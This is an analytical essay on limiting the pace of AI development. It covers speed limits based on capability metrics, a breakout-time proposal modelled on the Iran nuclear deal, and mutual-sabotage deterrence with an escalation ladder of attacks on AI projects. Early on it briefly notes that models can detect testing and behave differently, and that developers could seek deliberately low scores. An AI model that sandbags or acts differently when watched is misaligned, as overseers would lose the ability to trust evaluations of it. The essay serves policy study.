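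OpenAI's agents succeeded 46 percent of the time on research tasks of two to four hours, which suggests how large the gap is. If the task length at which they succeed half the time is about three hours, it is at most a fifth of METR's value for Mythos Preview, which came from a suite on which models were already doing well months earlier. Starting from three hours, the two-month line is 6.8 doublings away instead of 4.4.

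Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data like these that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He says that at an 80 percent success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's people may know the projects well, which makes their tasks look shorter. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, but it found similar exponential trends in other fields it examined, so a short horizon on messy work may reflect a delay more than a barrier.

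A halting rule would also give developers close to the limit a reason to seek a low score, which they could get by using weaker software around the model or giving it less time to think. At present they gain from high scores, so outsiders mostly worry about exaggeration. Models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

### Calls for a slower pace

On September 28, 2026, the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The paper has more than 20 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*. They warn that it may be too late to act once an intelligence explosion begins. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close"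 if AI begins improving itself*, reports that they also say one is far from certain, because computing limits, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it.

Infocom gives the fullest account of proposed government action. Companies would have to report the share of research that AI carries out, the pace of progress, how they divide their research spending, and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. Auditors would work inside the companies. Governments could cap the rate at which capabilities grow, and someone with the power to stop high-stakes experiments would monitor them. Countries could also agree on a pace of progress and verify it, so that nobody who slowed down had to fear falling behind.

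Reporting is the easier part, and OpenAI also wants it to be mandatory. Some of the indicators are already changing quickly. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. But none of the accounts of the paper gives a value at which anyone would have to act.

An official with the power to stop experiments could halt a run because its early results look alarming, even if the run is within every limit. This would work well inside one country. Rival countries would find it harder to rely on, because each would have to trust the other's officials to use a power that no outsider could see them use.

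Two other texts from 2026 refer to pacing in their titles: the letter "Pacing the Frontier" and *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei proposed independent evaluators inside companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these on its own. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Trump's opposition matters most for an agreement between rival countries, since companies can't make one on behalf of the United States.

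### What to measure speed on

A speed limit on AI progress needs a scale, and one candidate is Epoch's Capabilities Index. It combines results from many tests into a single score, so it can still measure progress after models master one of them. The best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rate of about 16 points a year.

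If governments had agreed in 2025 on a limit of 15 points a year, Astra would have broken it by a point. Small revisions to the index could decide such a case, since Epoch's tables differ by a few tenths of a point from one edition to the next. Officials would also need to measure speed over a long enough period. Suppose each score could be off by 2 points either way, and the difference between two scores by about 3. If the true speed were 15 points a year, scores taken a year apart would give a result between 12 and 18, while scores taken three months apart could give anything from about 4 to 26.

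A limit based on a yearly average has the opposite weakness. A developer could release nothing for eleven months and then release a model with the whole year's gain, leaving no more time to respond than if there were no limit.

The index also covers only models that Epoch can test. In November, after an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, METR reported that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, improvement was 1.9 times as fast (interval 1.5 to 2.8).

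METR included models that Anthropic had not released. An earlier estimate without the newest of them was about 1.7 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one step up at Mythos. A rival government would be in roughly that position. Epoch's public record also looks steady, but it tracks the best model from any company, so it isn't directly comparable.

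METR's investigators had as much access as any outsider is likely to get, and their estimates still range from a mild acceleration to a tripling. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, but the bottom of the range is well below a doubling. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that the index measures easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real improvement. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence METR found most useful, to avoid helping competitors. Rivals trying to enforce a speed limit would face the same conflict, because the data that prove a company's speed may also help others match it.

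OpenAI proposed a different scale in November. According to thezvi, in *AI #196*, it published how the perplexity of its models after the main training phase had improved, and suggested that others use this measure for pacing. Perplexity, which is calculated from the loss, expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 6 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely options. Perplexity changes smoothly and doesn't rely on a set of tasks that models could eventually all solve, so it could reveal small changes in speed. But companies divide text into tokens differently, so they would need the same test text and a common unit to compare results. Perplexity after the main phase also omits gains from reinforcement learning or better software, so developers under a perplexity limit would shift their effort there.

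### Whether a speed limit is less arbitrary

The main attraction of a speed limit is that it can be set without guessing the level at which AI becomes dangerous. It also gives people more time, whatever that level is. If the horizon doubled every eight months instead of every four, it would take about 35 months instead of 17.5 to grow from 16 hours to two working months. A government that needed a year to recognize a problem and respond would then face models with a horizon 2.8 times longer, instead of eight times longer. But a speed limit does not require anyone to stop, so models would still eventually pass every dangerous level.

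A speed limit is as arbitrary as a limit on the level, because nothing distinguishes 15 points a year from 14 or 16. One speed that does stand out is that of the recent past, since both sides might think of "no faster than before" as a rule. They would still have to choose a period. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before it, so the old speed could be 15 points a year or about 8. METR has a similar worry about its Anthropic estimate, since growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

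The same speed limit for everyone would also preserve the leader's lead. If one country is 10 points ahead and both gain the permitted 8 points a year, it stays 10 points ahead for as long as the agreement lasts. The country behind would have good reason to refuse. A limit on the level would bind the leader first and let the other country catch up. Negotiators could allow the follower a higher speed, but they would first have to agree on who is ahead and by how much.

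Zero also stands out as a speed limit. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, reports that AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called in November for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. "No progress" is as simple a rule as "no gas", but someone would have to decide what counts as progress. OpenAI tripled Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two software settings, without training anything, and a country that did the same during a pause could say that its model hadn't improved.

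## Breakout time in the Iran nuclear deal and in a proposal for AI

Anyone who sets a limit for AI has to guess where the danger begins. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had to guess less, because engineers can calculate roughly how much uranium a bomb needs and how long a given plant would take to produce it. They decided that Iran should always be about a year away from having enough for a bomb, then chose limits to keep it there. A proposal from September 2026 would define a pause in AI development in the same way.

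### How much uranium counts as a bomb's worth

Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form needed for weapons. Centrifuges enrich uranium, or raise this share, by spinning it as a gas at high speed. Power reactor fuel typically contains less than 5 percent uranium-235, and the uranium in weapons about 90 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

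The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, uses a unit called the significant quantity, which its safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during production. The IAEA also estimates how long a country that had prepared everything else would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb.

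| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Metal, 20 percent or more uranium-235 | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Oxide and other compounds, 20 percent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks |
| Used reactor fuel, 20 percent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The IAEA uses these times to decide how quickly its inspectors must be able to detect missing material. If a country could finish the parts in ten days, a monthly visit would come too late. For reactor fuel enriched to below 20 percent, a monthly visit would leave months to respond.

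Even these quantities are disputed. In a paper published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, analysts from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental organization, repeat their argument that the figure for highly enriched uranium is about eight times too high. If they are right, a skilled designer would need only about 3 kilograms of uranium-235. The amount of material needed for a nuclear explosion depends on who is building the bomb, even though the explosion itself is unmistakable.

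### The 20 percent boundary

By the IAEA's figures, a significant quantity of uranium weighs 125 kilograms at exactly 20 percent enrichment and about 377 kilograms at 19.9 percent. The uranium is nearly the same at both levels, so the threefold difference comes from the accounting rule.

Counting atoms shows how continuous the scale is. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. Suppose a plant removes only uranium-238 atoms.

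| Enrichment | Atoms removed | Share of the removals needed for 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 3.67 percent | 809 | 82% |
| 20 percent | 965 | 97% |
| 60 percent | 988 | 99.6% |
| 90 percent | 992 | 100% |

Real plants also lose some uranium-235, and the number of atoms removed only approximates the effort. But the count shows why a country with uranium enriched to 60 percent is much closer to a bomb than the percentage suggests, and it shows no sudden change at 20 percent.

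The boundary has some technical basis, however. Glaser (2006), in *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors*, reviewed the case for using fuel just under 20 percent in research reactors. Highly enriched fuel is easier to turn into a weapon before it goes into the reactor, but fuel with little enrichment produces more plutonium, which can also be used in a bomb. A level in between is a sensible compromise, though it doesn't have to be 20 percent.

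Experts still disagree about the 20 percent limit on enrichment for civilian uranium. Kemp and colleagues proposed lowering it to 10 or 12 percent because they think a bomb made from uranium enriched to just below 20 percent is conceivable. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, found their argument unconvincing and wanted a limit that balances the risk against the benefits of better reactors. *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* cites US laboratory reports that describe such a bomb as impractical but not impossible. Yet uranium enriched to less than 20 percent never qualifies for the strictest security category, however much of it is in one place.

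The 20 percent boundary has nevertheless lasted. The IAEA's first safeguards glossary, published in 1980, already used it, according to an account quoted by Moore (2025) in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, and US law uses the same figure. The boundary has also influenced reactor design. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that many planned reactors would use uranium enriched to just below 20 percent. Their designers all know where the line is, which is what Schelling thought a convention could achieve.

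### Three limits that add up to a year

When negotiators announced the outline of the deal in April 2015, American officials thought Iran could produce enough material for one weapon in two to three months. The outline, which the White House published as *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, would extend this time to at least a year and keep it there for at least ten years. The final *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) contained the three main limits.

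| | Before the deal | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | About 19,000 installed | 5,060 of the oldest type | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | Some uranium up to 20 percent | 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |

More centrifuges shorten breakout time, and so does a larger or more enriched stock, because it leaves them less to do. The 300-kilogram limit refers to the weight of a gas that is about two thirds uranium, so at 3.67 percent enrichment the permitted stock contained about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of what the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. Iran would have had to start from natural uranium to get the rest.

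The limit on centrifuges would probably not have been enough by itself. If breakout time rose in proportion as the number of machines fell, going from 19,000 to 5,060 would have lengthened it from two to three months to between 7.5 and 11 months. The rest of the increase had to come from the smaller stock of enriched uranium and the removal of 1,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type.

Other combinations could have produced the same one-year breakout time, so neither 5,060 nor 300 is special. But if Iran asked for 500 more centrifuges, the negotiators could calculate how much the extra machines would shorten the breakout time and ask Iran to give up some of its stock in return. They could justify even an unusual number by its effect on breakout time, while Schelling's negotiator could defend 50 percent only by asking where else he could stop.

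Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on the National Security Council under President Obama, wrote that the one-year breakout time was meant to leave enough time for an international response. One year was also a round number that was easy to explain. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that breakout time had become a standard for judging the deal and had helped in "selling it politically".

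Breakout time was only a loose proxy for the danger. It measured how long Iran would need to make material for a weapon in its declared plants, although American officials had long thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. It also left out the work of building the weapon, which would have taken about another year, though Iran could have done that work while making the material. Because a secret plant would need both uranium and centrifuges, the deal also called for inspectors to monitor uranium mills for 25 years and the production of centrifuge parts for 20.

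### What happened to the limits after 2018

Iran initially gave up 98 percent of its uranium stock and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. President Trump announced the American withdrawal from the deal in May 2018. From July 2019 the IAEA found Iran exceeding some of the limits, and Iran cut back the monitoring the deal required.

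Breakout time then fell sharply. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) estimated that it was down to perhaps a few months by June 2021. An American official put it at as little as one week in March 2022. Another said "about 12 days" in early 2023, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran can make fissile material for a bomb 'in about 12 days'* (2023). In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that it was probably less than a week.

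Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. European governments then triggered the return of UN sanctions in September, and Iran declared the deal over in October. Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again in late February 2026. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but negotiations on new nuclear limits never got going, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

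Before the 2025 strikes, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. By November 2026 they could not locate Iran's 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material. If enriched to 60 percent, the highly enriched stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, a little more than ten significant quantities. This agrees with the IAEA director general's statement, reported in Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs. The agency also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment facility at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the 2025 strikes began, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026).

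Nobody outside Iran can now calculate a reliable breakout time. The US director of national intelligence testified in March 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment. Breakout could take a long time if that is still true and the uranium stock is under rubble, but it could take only days if Iran has recovered the stock and has a hidden plant.

The two sides also disagree about when inspections should resume. On November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded immediate inspections. Iran, Russia and China had said the day before that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats ended, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*.

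### Whether arbitrary numbers caused the failure

Iran had accepted the deal's limits in exchange for relief from sanctions, and it had less reason to keep them once the United States left the deal and withdrew that relief. Iran eventually built up a stock at least thirty times the permitted size, and everyone could see that it had exceeded the limits. If the deal had failed because its numbers were arbitrary, the parties would probably have quarreled over small excesses, such as a stock of 310 kilograms or enrichment to 3.8 percent.

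Iran later also crossed a well-known line, the 20 percent boundary, which was the obvious place to stop between 3.67 percent and weapons grade. It went on to enrich uranium to 60 percent, and by then it could have reached weapons grade in about a week. Nearly six years passed between the first report that Iran had exceeded a limit and the American strikes. The year of breakout time was meant to give governments time to respond, but they could not agree on a response as that time shrank.

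The deal also had two design weaknesses. Its limits on enrichment capacity were due to start expiring in January 2026, so the one-year breakout time would have begun to shrink even if every party had stayed in it. FDD, a think tank critical of the agreement, objects in *Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress* that the deal permitted a massive expansion of enrichment later.

The other weakness was that the limits depended on Iran's skills staying the same. While it was outside the limits, Iran learned to run more advanced centrifuges. State Department officials concluded that even a full return to the deal, with its limits of 5,060 centrifuges and 300 kilograms, would have left breakout time below the year those limits guaranteed in 2015. The problem was the loose link between the limits and breakout time, rather than an arbitrary choice of where to set them, and governments could not fix it by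 restoring the old numbers.

### A breakout time for AI

The September 2026 proposal, posted online before that month's summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, applies this method to AI. It would cap AI capabilities at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. These include fully autonomous recursive self-improvement and the ability to carry out biological attacks on people.

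Banning only the dangerous capabilities would not be enough, according to the proposal, because better AI speeds up the development of its successors. The last fifth of the way to danger would therefore take less time than the fifth before it. A model at 80 percent of the dangerous level might itself be harmless but leave a violator too close to that level for others to react in time.

The proposal contrasts this with uranium, on the grounds that each pound takes the same amount of work to enrich. That is true of identical pounds, but enrichment also goes much faster at the end of the scale than at the start, as Iran's 60 percent stock showed. The more important difference is that engineers can calculate how much faster it goes, while nobody has such a calculation for AI.

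As in the Iran deal, negotiators could trade one limit against another. In the proposal's example, a pause that allows a more capable model but half as many chips might give the same breakout time. Officials could also lower the limit on capability later. Suppose the limit is Model 8, which is 20 percent more capable than Model 7, and someone leaks a training method that is 20 percent more efficient. The authority in charge of the pause should then strongly consider ordering the destruction of Model 8's weights (its parameters) and making Model 7 the new limit.

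The author expects full recursive self-improvement within one to two years at the current pace. Today's best models would therefore be at the line only if that is two years away and the required lead is also two years. Otherwise they would be over it, by up to two years' progress. The author's "gut instinct" is to destroy at least the weights of GPT-6 and of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, but the draft treaty discussed earlier lets people keep using existing models.

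### The rule as a formula

Stated generally, the rule is:

time from line to danger > time to detect + time to decide + time to act + margin

To turn this into a limit on capability, call the dangerous level D and the required lead T. If capability doubles every d months, the line is at:

line = D / 2^(T/d)

Suppose it would take 12 months, including a margin, to detect a violation, decide on a response and carry it out. If capability doubles every four months, it doubles three times in that period, so the line is at D/8. If it doubles every two months, it doubles six times, so the line is at D/64.

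| Doubling time | 12-month lead | 24-month lead | 36-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | D/2.8 | D/8 | D/23 |
| 4 months | D/8 | D/64 | D/512 |
| 2 months | D/64 | D/4,096 | D/262,144 |

These fractions can be applied to real models if D is the two-month time horizon suggested as a stopping line in May, which is 334 working hours. With a doubling time of four months, a 12-month lead would put the line at about 42 hours and a 24-month lead at about 5 hours. A 36-month lead would put it at 39 minutes, below the 59 minutes that METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nobody has shown that the danger begins at a two-month horizon, but the example uses different numbers from the proposal and leads to the same conclusion, that a lead of two years or more would put the line below models that already exist.

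### What the rule settles and what it leaves open

This rule gives a reason for drawing the line where it is. A government asked why it insists on D/8 instead of D/7 can answer that D/7 would leave it about three weeks less to respond. If its rival says that the response would take ten months instead of twelve, the two can examine the facts behind their disagreement, such as how often inspectors visit or how quickly officials can shut down a data center.

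Response time isn't completely fixed, though. The proposal calls for a real lead of at least one year, partly because many organizations hold their top-level meetings once a year, and describes this choice as somewhat arbitrary. The Iranian case suggests the time to decide is the hardest part to estimate. Inspectors reported the excesses, but governments took years to settle on a response. If rivals took that long over an AI violation, a lead of one year would be far too short.

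The larger difficulty is that the formula also requires D and the growth rate, and nobody knows either. Overestimating D by a given factor shortens the lead by a fixed amount of time. If danger begins at half the assumed level, a line at D/8 is only two doublings below it, and the lead falls from 12 months to eight. If danger begins at a tenth, the line is already above the danger level.

If the estimated growth rate is wrong, every doubling takes a different amount of time than expected. With a line at D/8, three doublings below D, a real doubling time of two months instead of four cuts the lead from twelve months to six. Growth might also accelerate because AI helps with the research. If the three doublings took four months, two months and one month, the lead would be seven months.

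The relevant rate is that of a violator during a pause, but published charts follow leading companies, which have huge numbers of chips and no reason to hide. A violator would probably have fewer chips and would have to work in secret, which should slow it down, but it might also have stolen a better method. Nobody has observed this rate, and it can't be observed before a violation.

The two governments would therefore argue about the numbers used to set the line instead of the line itself. Engineers could check one another's calculations for Iran, but for AI, the side that wanted a higher line could choose a higher D or a slower growth rate from the published estimates and defend either in good faith.

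Frequently revising a limit between rivals weakens it, and giving officials the power to lower it could also tempt a country to cheat in a new way. If only one country had Model 8, its rival could anonymously leak an efficient training method to get the authority to lower the limit and order Model 8's destruction.

### The price of a wide margin

The proposal handles the uncertainty by leaving a wide margin. Its author would rather a pause aim for three years and give one than aim for one year and give four months. This is a sensible way to handle an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of three, because it works without an exact value of D as long as the error is unlikely to exceed the margin.

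But with a four-month doubling time, each extra year of margin lowers the line eightfold. Governments would be asking companies to destroy products that people already use, and the country with the best models would lose the most. Iran accepted the loss of nearly all its stock in return for relief from sanctions. It is less obvious what the United States would receive for destroying its leading models, apart from a matching promise by China.

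Inspectors would also struggle to verify that a company had destroyed a model. They could weigh Iran's uranium and count its centrifuges, but a company can copy a model's weights onto ordinary storage drives, so watching it delete one copy proves little about the others. Even after deleting every copy, the developers would keep what they learned by building the model, just as Iran kept its experience with advanced centrifuges. They could probably rebuild it faster than they first built it, so the real lead would be shorter than one calculated from the remaining models.

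Models with public weights limit how far back the line can be moved, because nobody can recall every copy. By the proposal's estimate, the best of these are six to eight months behind the leading closed models. If the closed models are one to two years from the danger, the public ones are about 18 to 32 months from it at the current pace. Destroying every closed model might therefore not provide a lead of two years, and could not provide one of three.

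Governments that wanted more time would have to slow violators by limiting their access to chips. The author thinks this is more feasible than controlling centrifuges, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines needed to manufacture the most advanced chips, and makes only about 60 a year. That would help governments control future chips, but many chips already exist, and governments don't have a good record of where they are.

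## Mutual sabotage between rivals and its undefined red line

A pause built around breakout time needs both governments to sign an agreement and admit inspectors. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to restrain each other with threats instead. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate.

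Suppose one country is about to develop AI far more capable than anyone else's. It could use the AI to dominate its rivals, or it could lose control of the AI, which might then destroy everyone. Either possibility gives the rivals a reason to sabotage the project, and a government that expects sabotage may decide not to start.

### From espionage to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as a ladder.

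1. Espionage: intelligence agencies read an AI developer's messages and break into its staff's phones.
2. Covert sabotage: hackers or insiders tamper with training data or model weights, or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model is disappointing.
3. Open cyberattacks: hackers disable a data center's cooling or a nearby power plant.
4. Physical attacks on data centers or their power plants.
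5. Broader hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. They want governments to explain the escalation ladder to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes an attack on a training run for the start of a war. They also want governments to build data centers far from cities.

They also claim that MAIM already describes the relationship between the AI powers. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground would take three to five times as long. A single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would let a rival spy on most AI companies. If sabotage is this easy, rivals don't need a treaty and only have to recognize the position they are in.

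The claim is hard to test because training runs vary unpredictably even when nobody interferes. A victim of covert sabotage might blame bad luck, so a lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none have happened. But sabotage can't deter a government that doesn't know about it. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that deterrence requires each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, and it isn't clear that this condition is met.

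### What would trigger an attack

The threat of sabotage applies to "destabilizing" projects, but the paper gives no measure that separates them from ordinary ones. It lists setting escalation thresholds among the "wicked" problems, which have no clean technical solution. The trigger is in effect a rival's opinion, because a country can expect to lose its project if any rival believes the risk is unacceptable.

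Hendrycks later named thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as an example of a red line. The paper calls this an intelligence recursion and describes a scenario with 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at about 100 times human speed. Hendrycks expects a recursion to take months, during which rivals could notice and disrupt it.

An appendix to the paper also lists highly sophisticated cyberattacks and expert-level virology as critical capabilities. A few weeks after OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the American and Chinese presidents met and agreed to hold talks about AI. Neither government publicly treated cyber capability as a red line.

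Sabotage has to come after a rival can recognize that a project is dangerous but before the project succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that even a modest recursion might speed up progress tenfold. At that speed, if a government tried covert sabotage for a month and open cyberattacks for another month before launching missiles, the project could meanwhile make up to 20 months of progress at the old pace, minus any delay the attacks caused. Escalating slowly gives the other side a chance to back down, but a government that recognizes the danger late may not have time to do so.

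### Seven conditions for deterrence

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the idea against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Late recognition affects most of them.

| Condition | Effect of late recognition |
|---|---|
| Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | Strong: a developer may reach dangerous AI in small steps, with a few people still involved |
| The deterring side can monitor the line | Strong: proof may arrive after the crossing |
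| It can communicate the line clearly | Some: "fully automated" is easy to say but hard to apply to research that is 95 percent automated |
| It is able to carry out its threat | Strong: sabotage has less time to work |
| It is willing to carry out its threat | Some: leaders have to attack on doubtful evidence |
| The threatened cost outweighs the gain | Some: a project close to success has more reason to press on |
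| The other side responds to costs and benefits | Little |

MIRI considers the first three conditions the main weakness. If the line is at automated research, a government would react about as late as it could. A rival could also approach the line by "salami slicing", taking steps so small that none of them clearly justifies an attack.

Moving the red line back to the abilities that make automated research possible would create other problems. A model that is better at ordinary programming is probably better at AI research too, so a threat against improving AI research ability would also cover improvements in ordinary programming. A foreign government would have to judge from a distance abilities that even the developers can't reliably predict.

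Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give governments leverage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a government would need those inspections to detect that a rival had crossed the red line, and it can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't detect. It could threaten unrelated targets instead, but that would be much more dangerous.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers can restore a saved version of a model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed development but didn't stop it. There have been few of these exercises, and their results depend on what the players think sabotage can do.

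As an alternative, MIRI suggests tying the threat of attack to a red line that is earlier and easier to see, such as advanced chip production or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Both sides would give up some benefits of advanced AI to keep to that line.

### Doubts about what rivals could see

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. They think AI lacks four of them: a clear red line, visible attacks, certainty about who attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three. A missile launch is a single unmistakable event, but if the United States moves gradually toward superintelligence, China has no obvious step at which to act.

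They also point out that governments see training a model as normal and bombing a data center as outrageous. China might fear the response even to a cyberattack, since American policy in 2018 allowed nuclear retaliation against a sufficiently damaging one. A rival also may not need to attack if it can stay close behind or steal the leading model.

A defender of MAIM replied in the comments that what matters is the gap in capabilities, which a recursion could widen quickly. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind. If the leader sped up tenfold, it could make as much progress in those six months as it would have made in five years at the old pace. This is a good answer to the claim that a small lead is harmless, but it also means the gap might look small until shortly before it became dangerous.

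*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes four obstacles to monitoring a rival's AI progress. Chips and data centers are unreliable proxies, because better algorithms can matter just as much. The R1 model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek developed at much lower cost than comparable American models, surprised senior officials in Washington in January 2025. Progress may also come too quickly for intelligence agencies to follow, and research takes place at many sites. Espionage is provocative, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can probably steal its methods too.

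Arnold thinks uncertainty could push both sides toward attacking first, because each might expect the other to attack if it suspects a breakthrough.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney divides the prediction behind MAIM into three steps and estimates the probability of each. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. He gives a 60 percent chance that, in that case, China's attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then another 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The combined probability is about 25 percent. The figures are one analyst's judgment, but they show how a prediction can be unlikely even when each of its steps is fairly likely.

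### The defense of an ambiguous line

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja (2025) answered these critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that a recursion is a usable red line because, by most projections, it would take months to years to produce superintelligence. If that is too little time, inspections could help governments enforce an earlier line.

Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws use vague words such as "reasonable" and still constrain people. Governments could begin with an ambiguous threat and clarify it through talks. If talks failed, a small act of sabotage would show the other side that it had gone too far. But they accept that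 some thresholds, such as "AGI", are too vague to be useful.

Delaney offers a similar defense. NATO has no exact rule for when it will shoot down a Russian aircraft, but Russia would probably send more of them if it knew that NATO never would.

These examples support ambiguity about how much is too much. They are less convincing for AI because everyone would know that a blackout or an incursion had happened, and would only have to decide whether it was serious enough to respond to. With a hidden research project, a government may not know whether there is anything to respond to. Finding out can take time, even with a company's cooperation. If a recursion took three months, an investigation as long as METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic would take up most of that time.

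Hendrycks and Khoja have a stronger reply to complaints about poor visibility. They argue that any race to superintelligence would leave governments frightened and badly informed, even without MAIM, and that escalation ladders and inspections would at least give them some structure for handling that fear. Sabotage could also be useful without stopping a determined rival, since the threat might push the rival toward slower and safer methods or force it to spend money on protection.

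Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. That precedent is not encouraging, because the strikes came late and inspectors lost track of the uranium afterward. An attack on a data center might similarly destroy chips but leave the attacker knowing less about the rival's remaining models.

### When most alarms are false

A hypothetical example shows why imperfect intelligence is a problem. A government suspects 1,000 foreign AI projects, and 5 percent of them are over its red line. Its analysts flag 80 percent of those, but also wrongly flag 10 percent of the rest.

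| | Over the line | Not over the line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| All suspected projects | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30 percent, are right. Most are false because there are 19 harmless projects for every dangerous one, not because the analysts are especially bad at their work.

A government might still attack on such evidence. To minimize expected harm, it should attack if it thinks ignoring a dangerous project would be more than about 2.4 times as bad as attacking a harmless one. Leaders who fear permanent domination could easily think so, and about seven in ten of their attacks would then hit harmless projects.

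The threat would also deter much less. Suppose a country has ten suspected projects, all harmless. If the errors are independent, its rival has a 65 percent chance of flagging at least one of them. If one of the ten is over the line, the chance rises to 92 percent. The country would risk an attack in either case, so it would gain less from staying behind the line. It would also have reason to hide and fortify even its harmless projects, which would make its rival's later intelligence worse.

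The government could wait for more evidence by checking every flagged project again. If the error rates stay the same and the errors are independent, 77 percent of the projects flagged twice are over the line. A third check raises this to 96 percent, but by then the analysts have missed about half of the dangerous projects. If the checks are three months apart, the third comes six months after the first. During a tenfold acceleration, six months brings five years of progress at the old pace, so a government that waited until it was nearly certain would again recognize the danger late.

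Repeated checks would probably help less than this, because their errors are unlikely to be independent. In an example Arnold gives in AI Frontiers, American analysts mistake a Chinese stockpile of chips for a push toward superintelligence when China is preparing a national cloud service. The stockpile would look just as suspicious at another check three months later.

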